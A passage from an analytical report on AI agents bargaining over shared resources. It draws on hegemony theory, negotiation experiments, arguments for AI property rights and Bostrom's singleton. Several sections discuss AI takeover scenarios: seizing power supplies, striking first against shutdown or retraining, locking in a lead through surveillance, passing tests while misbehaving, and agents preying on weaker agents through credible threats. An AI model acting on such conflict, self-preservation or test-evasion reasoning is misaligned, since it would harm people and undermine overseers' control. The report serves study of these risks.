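Even by the least demanding standard, which compares a deal with no deal rather than with a fair split, an agent that accepts a loss has harmed its user. In 200 of the tournament's cases, any agreement meant a loss for at least one side. Sellers almost always refused such deals, except when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Judging from the published averages, neither seems to have sold at a loss to any other buyer, and o3 seems to have been involved in about 50 of the 55 loss-making sales.

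If an item is worth 40 to the buyer, the seller's limit is 50 and they trade at 38, the buyer gains 2, the seller loses 12 and the total falls by 10. Such a trade is predation in its fullest form. Trades between the same sellers and weaker buyers provide a good control, because the sellers were safe in those. But o3, the stronger buyer, didn't know the seller's limit, so it couldn't tell whether it was driving a hard bargain or causing the seller a loss. The prompt also recommended pressure tactics to every model. The evidence shows that a stronger agent harmed weaker ones, but not that it intended to.

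Weak agents can also lose money when nobody is exploiting them. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the mid-tier models in 0.6% and the flagships never. Many of these negotiations were between copies of the same model, so many of the losses were probably mistakes. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that calculates the profit before an agent signs. This would prevent losses from both mistakes and exploitation, but it would still allow a contract that gave the other side 99% of the surplus.

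This report defines predation by a stricter comparison, with how the weaker party would do among equals. The comparison can be made directly in Project Deal because everyone in two of the markets had Opus. By that standard, Haiku users suffered mild predation, losing a few dollars per item that they would have kept among equals. This is a judgment about the result. The Opus agents did what their users wanted, and most people on both sides seem to have been content.

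But "equals" could also mean that everyone has the weaker model. The choice of definition may matter little for a simple sale, because two weak agents and two strong ones might settle on similar prices, but it matters a lot when a strong agent also discovers a better deal. In the example with the bike and the rug, B got 55 from dealing with the strong agent. It would have got 40 if both agents had been weak, and might have got 80 if both had been strong. The strong agent therefore gave B 15 compared with two weak agents, but took 25 from it compared with two strong ones.

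I would be misleading to treat either answer as the only correct one.

The comparison with two weak agents shows whether B's user should welcome a strong counterpart. The comparison with two strong agents matters more to anyone deciding who should have access to which models, because it measures what B's user loses by not having a strong agent.

Even between equals, the split depends on which model both sides use. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a buyer would keep about 40% of the surplus if both sides used OpenAI's models and about 70% if both used Alibaba's. The Nash solution avoids this problem because it depends only on what the two sides gain, not on how any model behaves. But it requires knowing what each side really wants, which is possible in an experiment but rarely in a market. It also ignores effort, so it would give nothing extra to an agent that did all the work of finding the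 deal.

When Nadia's agent offers to swap places in tonight's queue, Rosa's agent can't calculate the Nash bargaining solution because it has no information about what the swap is worth to Nadia. But it can check whether the swap would leave Rosa better off, and request offers for the same place from Viktor's and Omar's agents. The check protects Rosa from a loss, and a competing offer would limit how much of the gain Nadia's agent could keep.

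## Where the comparison between states and AI agents breaks down

Scholars developed theories of hegemony and predation to explain rulers and states. Rulers and states depend on other people's work, usually hold their position for years, pursue their own interests and find it hard to make binding commitments. An AI agent may differ in each of these respects, and not always for the worse.

### A ruler that can do the work itself

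In the simplest example of Olson's stationary bandit, the ruler takes 25 of an output of 50 and leaves the rest so that its subjects keep producing. An AI ruler might also be able to take over its subjects' land and tools and do the work itself. If it would net 20 after costs, it does better by taxing them. If it would net 30, it does better by pushing them out. The ruler then gains 5, its subjects lose everything and the total falls from 50 to 30. An encompassing interest doesn't protect them, because it gives the ruler a reason to care about output but not about who produces it.

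The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

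Human work could stay valuable to AI systems for the same reason, even after they surpass people at every task, but this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live, it would rather pay people to maintain its servers than use chip time to steer robots. But people do need energy, and as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

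Weaker AI agents are in a worse position than people because, like stronger agents, they need chips. Omar's agent draws on the same token budget as Nadia's. If it needs 2 million tokens for a job that hers can do with 1 million, hiring it wastes scarce computing power. A small model might do the job with less computing power, but then Nadia's agent could run a copy of that model itself. It would need Omar's agent only for things it can't copy, such as Omar's data or his permission.

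Comparative advantage also does little to explain how the two sides divide the gain. Alice would pay up to $500, but if Betty has no other work, she may have to accept $50. The argument depends on both sides keeping what they own, and Alice hires Betty partly because she isn't allowed to rob her.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to supply that missing assumption. They propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They worry about a violent conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. Current law lets a company shut down or retrain an AI it owns, which they argue gives each side a reason to strike first.

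In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. With enforceable contracts, the two sides can also trade, and each gains 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each has more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But it can defeat the argument altogether. If each trade matters δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

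3 / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.999, this is only 3,000, and no number of further trades will raise it to 5,000. Peace is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.9994. That means a gain a year from now has to matter at least 80% as much as a gain today if the two sides trade daily, and 99% as much if they trade monthly. The argument therefore works best when trade is frequent and valuable. Salib and Goldstein point out that even then, each side will keep the peace only if it expects the other to do so.

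They also argue that conflict is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40%, so both should prefer a deal that gives each of them more than 40%. The first row of the table is their example, and the other two rows change the odds of winning.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's expected share from war | People's expected share from war | Left to bargain over |
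|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Because war is wasteful, both sides do better with a deal in every row, but the deal need not be fair. People could end up with little more than 8% in the second row and 1% in the third.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade stops restraining an AI that can win a conflict with almost no losses, or that would save no scarce resource by hiring others. They think only an extraordinarily powerful system would meet either condition. That is plausible for an AI facing all of humanity, but Nadia's agent has to outmatch only three other agents, so a much smaller advantage would be enough.

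*Against Coercion* (2026) also argues for AI property rights, in this case over a system's own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and computing power. It argues that a superintelligence would keep to the bargain once it had those rights, partly because AI systems would need protection from one another. This is a good reason for most systems, but the strongest one needs such protection least.

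### How long a lead lasts

A state may dominate the world economy for decades, but leads among AI models have been much shorter. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between then and June 2026, the record changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at the average pace.

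OpenAI's lead was more secure than the changes in record holder make it look. OpenAI held the record for about 94% of the period, while Google DeepMind held it twice, for 16 and 23 days. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been catching up with closed models within months. Epoch AI found that from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the average pace, so four months may understate the lag. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are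 probably more reliable, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

Matching the performance of older AI models also becomes cheap very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

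At that rate, if an agent like Nadia's costs $130 a night today, Omar could have one for $10 in a year. But Nadia could then spend her $130 on a better agent. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability, so open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. A user can also stay ahead for longer than any one model does. If Nadia switches whenever a new model becomes the best, her agent will remain dominant for as long as she can outspend the others.

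Short leads don't necessarily turn agents into roving bandits, because agents deal with each other so often. Olson's ruler kept to its tax as long as the next year mattered at least half as much as the current one. A four-month lead covers about 120 nights of sharing the token budget, so on any one night the leading agent will almost certainly still be ahead the next. The greater danger is that an agent will use a short lead to secure gains that outlast it. Nadia's agent could use its four months to talk Omar's into a five-year contract, like the ruler who seizes a mill.

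### Could a lead become permanent?

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes how a lead could last indefinitely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and that better surveillance could then make its position permanent. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually.

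Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on two opposing forces. Suppose that each month the leader gains 1 point on the follower through ordinary research. A better model also speeds up the leader's research, which adds a fraction k of the existing gap. Meanwhile the follower closes a fraction c of the gap by copying the leader. If c is larger than k, the gap settles at

1 / (c − k)

With c = 0.125 and k = 0, the gap settles at 8 points. If k rises to 0.075, the gap settles at 20, and if k reaches 0.125, it never stops growing. The leader can make its lead permanent by raising k, for example by having AI systems do more of the research, or by lowering c, for example by blocking its rivals.

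The published figures don't show a runaway lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models widened slightly after October 2025, but the change is too small to infer much about k. The index mostly covers models that companies have released, so it would miss a lead that a company kept private. Access to computing power is very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

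A singleton would be the extreme case of a dominant provider. Bostrom argues that it could solve problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It would also remove the protections that now limit the damage a bad government can do. People can emigrate from a badly run state, other states can overtake or invade it, and its people can see how others live. Nobody could leave a singleton that covered the world. Bostrom also distinguishes a singleton that one group creates by winning a race from one that people agree on beforehand. Both could produce the same total benefits, but the agreed one could divide them more evenly.

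### Whose interests an agent serves

Hegemonic stability theory assumes that a state pursues its own interests. An AI agent acts on its instructions and the dispositions it acquired in training. If these lead it to serve everyone, it in effect has a stake of 1, which can make it a better provider of public goods than any hegemon.

An agent can also obey one owner more completely than any army or civil service. A warlord needs soldiers and tax collectors, who can refuse, desert or demand a share. If Nadia's agent does exactly what she wants, she doesn't need anyone else's cooperation to take Omar's tokens. A developer could restore some of the protection that comes from people being able to refuse by training the agent not to cheat other agents, but the developer would then be deciding what counts as cheating.

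*Worse Together* tests how much it matters whom an agent serves. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent serving every user with a separate agent for each user, running on the same model. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each, with up to five models. One setting was the token budget. In another, four programmers needed their corrections tested and merged before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all of them. In a third, urgent patients called a clinic with a full calendar, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit each one in. In the fourth, groups shared a food order or a booking.

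The table gives results for two of the settings. The programming figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 | 97 |
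| Programming, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 | 97 |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 | 95 |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 | 92 |

Some of the single agent's advantage came from having all the information. When the clinic's patients gave their details over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent succeeded in 93% of cases and separate agents in 57%. When each patient gave everything in one call, the rates were 97% and 93%. But in 80% of the cases of this kind that Opus 5's separate agents failed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. The agents often booked a later day rather than move somebody else's appointment.

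In the shared orders, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns succeeded under this rule, compared with 46% without it. Letting only one lead agent check out brought almost no improvement.

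A lead agent, meaning an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped more with the token budget. It improved results at every team size, even when it could only give advice. In teams of four and eight, leads told to rank jobs by value did better than a single agent serving everyone. In the programming setting, the Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one, once they all knew the order of priority. So a neutral leader can be useful, but sometimes a shared rule is enough.

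The study doesn't show what a more capable agent would do, because the same model played every role. The single agent also didn't belong to any one user. If Nadia owned it and it quietly favoured her jobs, the group might still do better than with four separate agents, even though Omar did worse. Paliskara and colleagues mainly measured total value, which wouldn't reveal this. They also chose how much each job was worth, so "best possible" partly reflects their judgment of whose work mattered.

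### Promises that others can check

A state can't prove that it will keep a promise, but software might be able to. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoners' dilemma. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In Keohane's version of the game, two such programs get 3 each. If Nadia replaced hers with one that defects, Omar's would detect the difference and defect too, leaving each with 2.

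Language models are much harder to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from these whether an agent will keep a promise. Companies also keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so a dominant agent is likely to be the hardest to inspect. Even if Omar could inspect Nadia's agent, he would need proof that she hadn't changed its instructions or replaced the model afterwards.

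Someone trading with a dominant AI agent could test a copy of it first, which no one can do with a dominant state. If the copy never cheated in 3,000 simulated trades, he could be 95% confident that the agent cheats in fewer than one in a thousand trades like those. But the result would be weak evidence about trades with much higher stakes, and an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass.

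Two copies of the same model may also trust each other because they expect to reason alike. Reasoning alike helps them coordinate only when they should do the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. After learning that the larger one had started working again, all nine Claude Haiku agents chose it in each of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. If each had chosen it with a probability of three-quarters, they would have completed about 7.4 on average.

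Contracts are a more familiar way to make a promise credible, but an agent that owns nothing can't pay damages, so its user has to. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give an AI system something of its own to lose. These rights would also let it build up wealth and power, so Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to them. They oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems because conflict is more likely when the two sides can't judge each other's strength. Contracts also work only for smaller promises. Courts can enforce a promise to deliver goods, but if an AI broke a promise not to destroy the other side, nobody would be left to sue.

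Credible commitments can also make predation easier, because they make threats credible as well as promises. Suppose Nadia's agent is the seller in the earlier sale with a surplus of 40, and can prove that it will never accept less than 95. Omar's agent can then take a gain of 5 or get nothing. Press and Dyson's extortioner benefits in the same way when its victim knows that the extortioner won't change its strategy. Omar's agent could protect itself by proving first that it will never pay more than 80. If both agents make such commitments without knowing about the other's, there is no sale and the whole surplus is lost.
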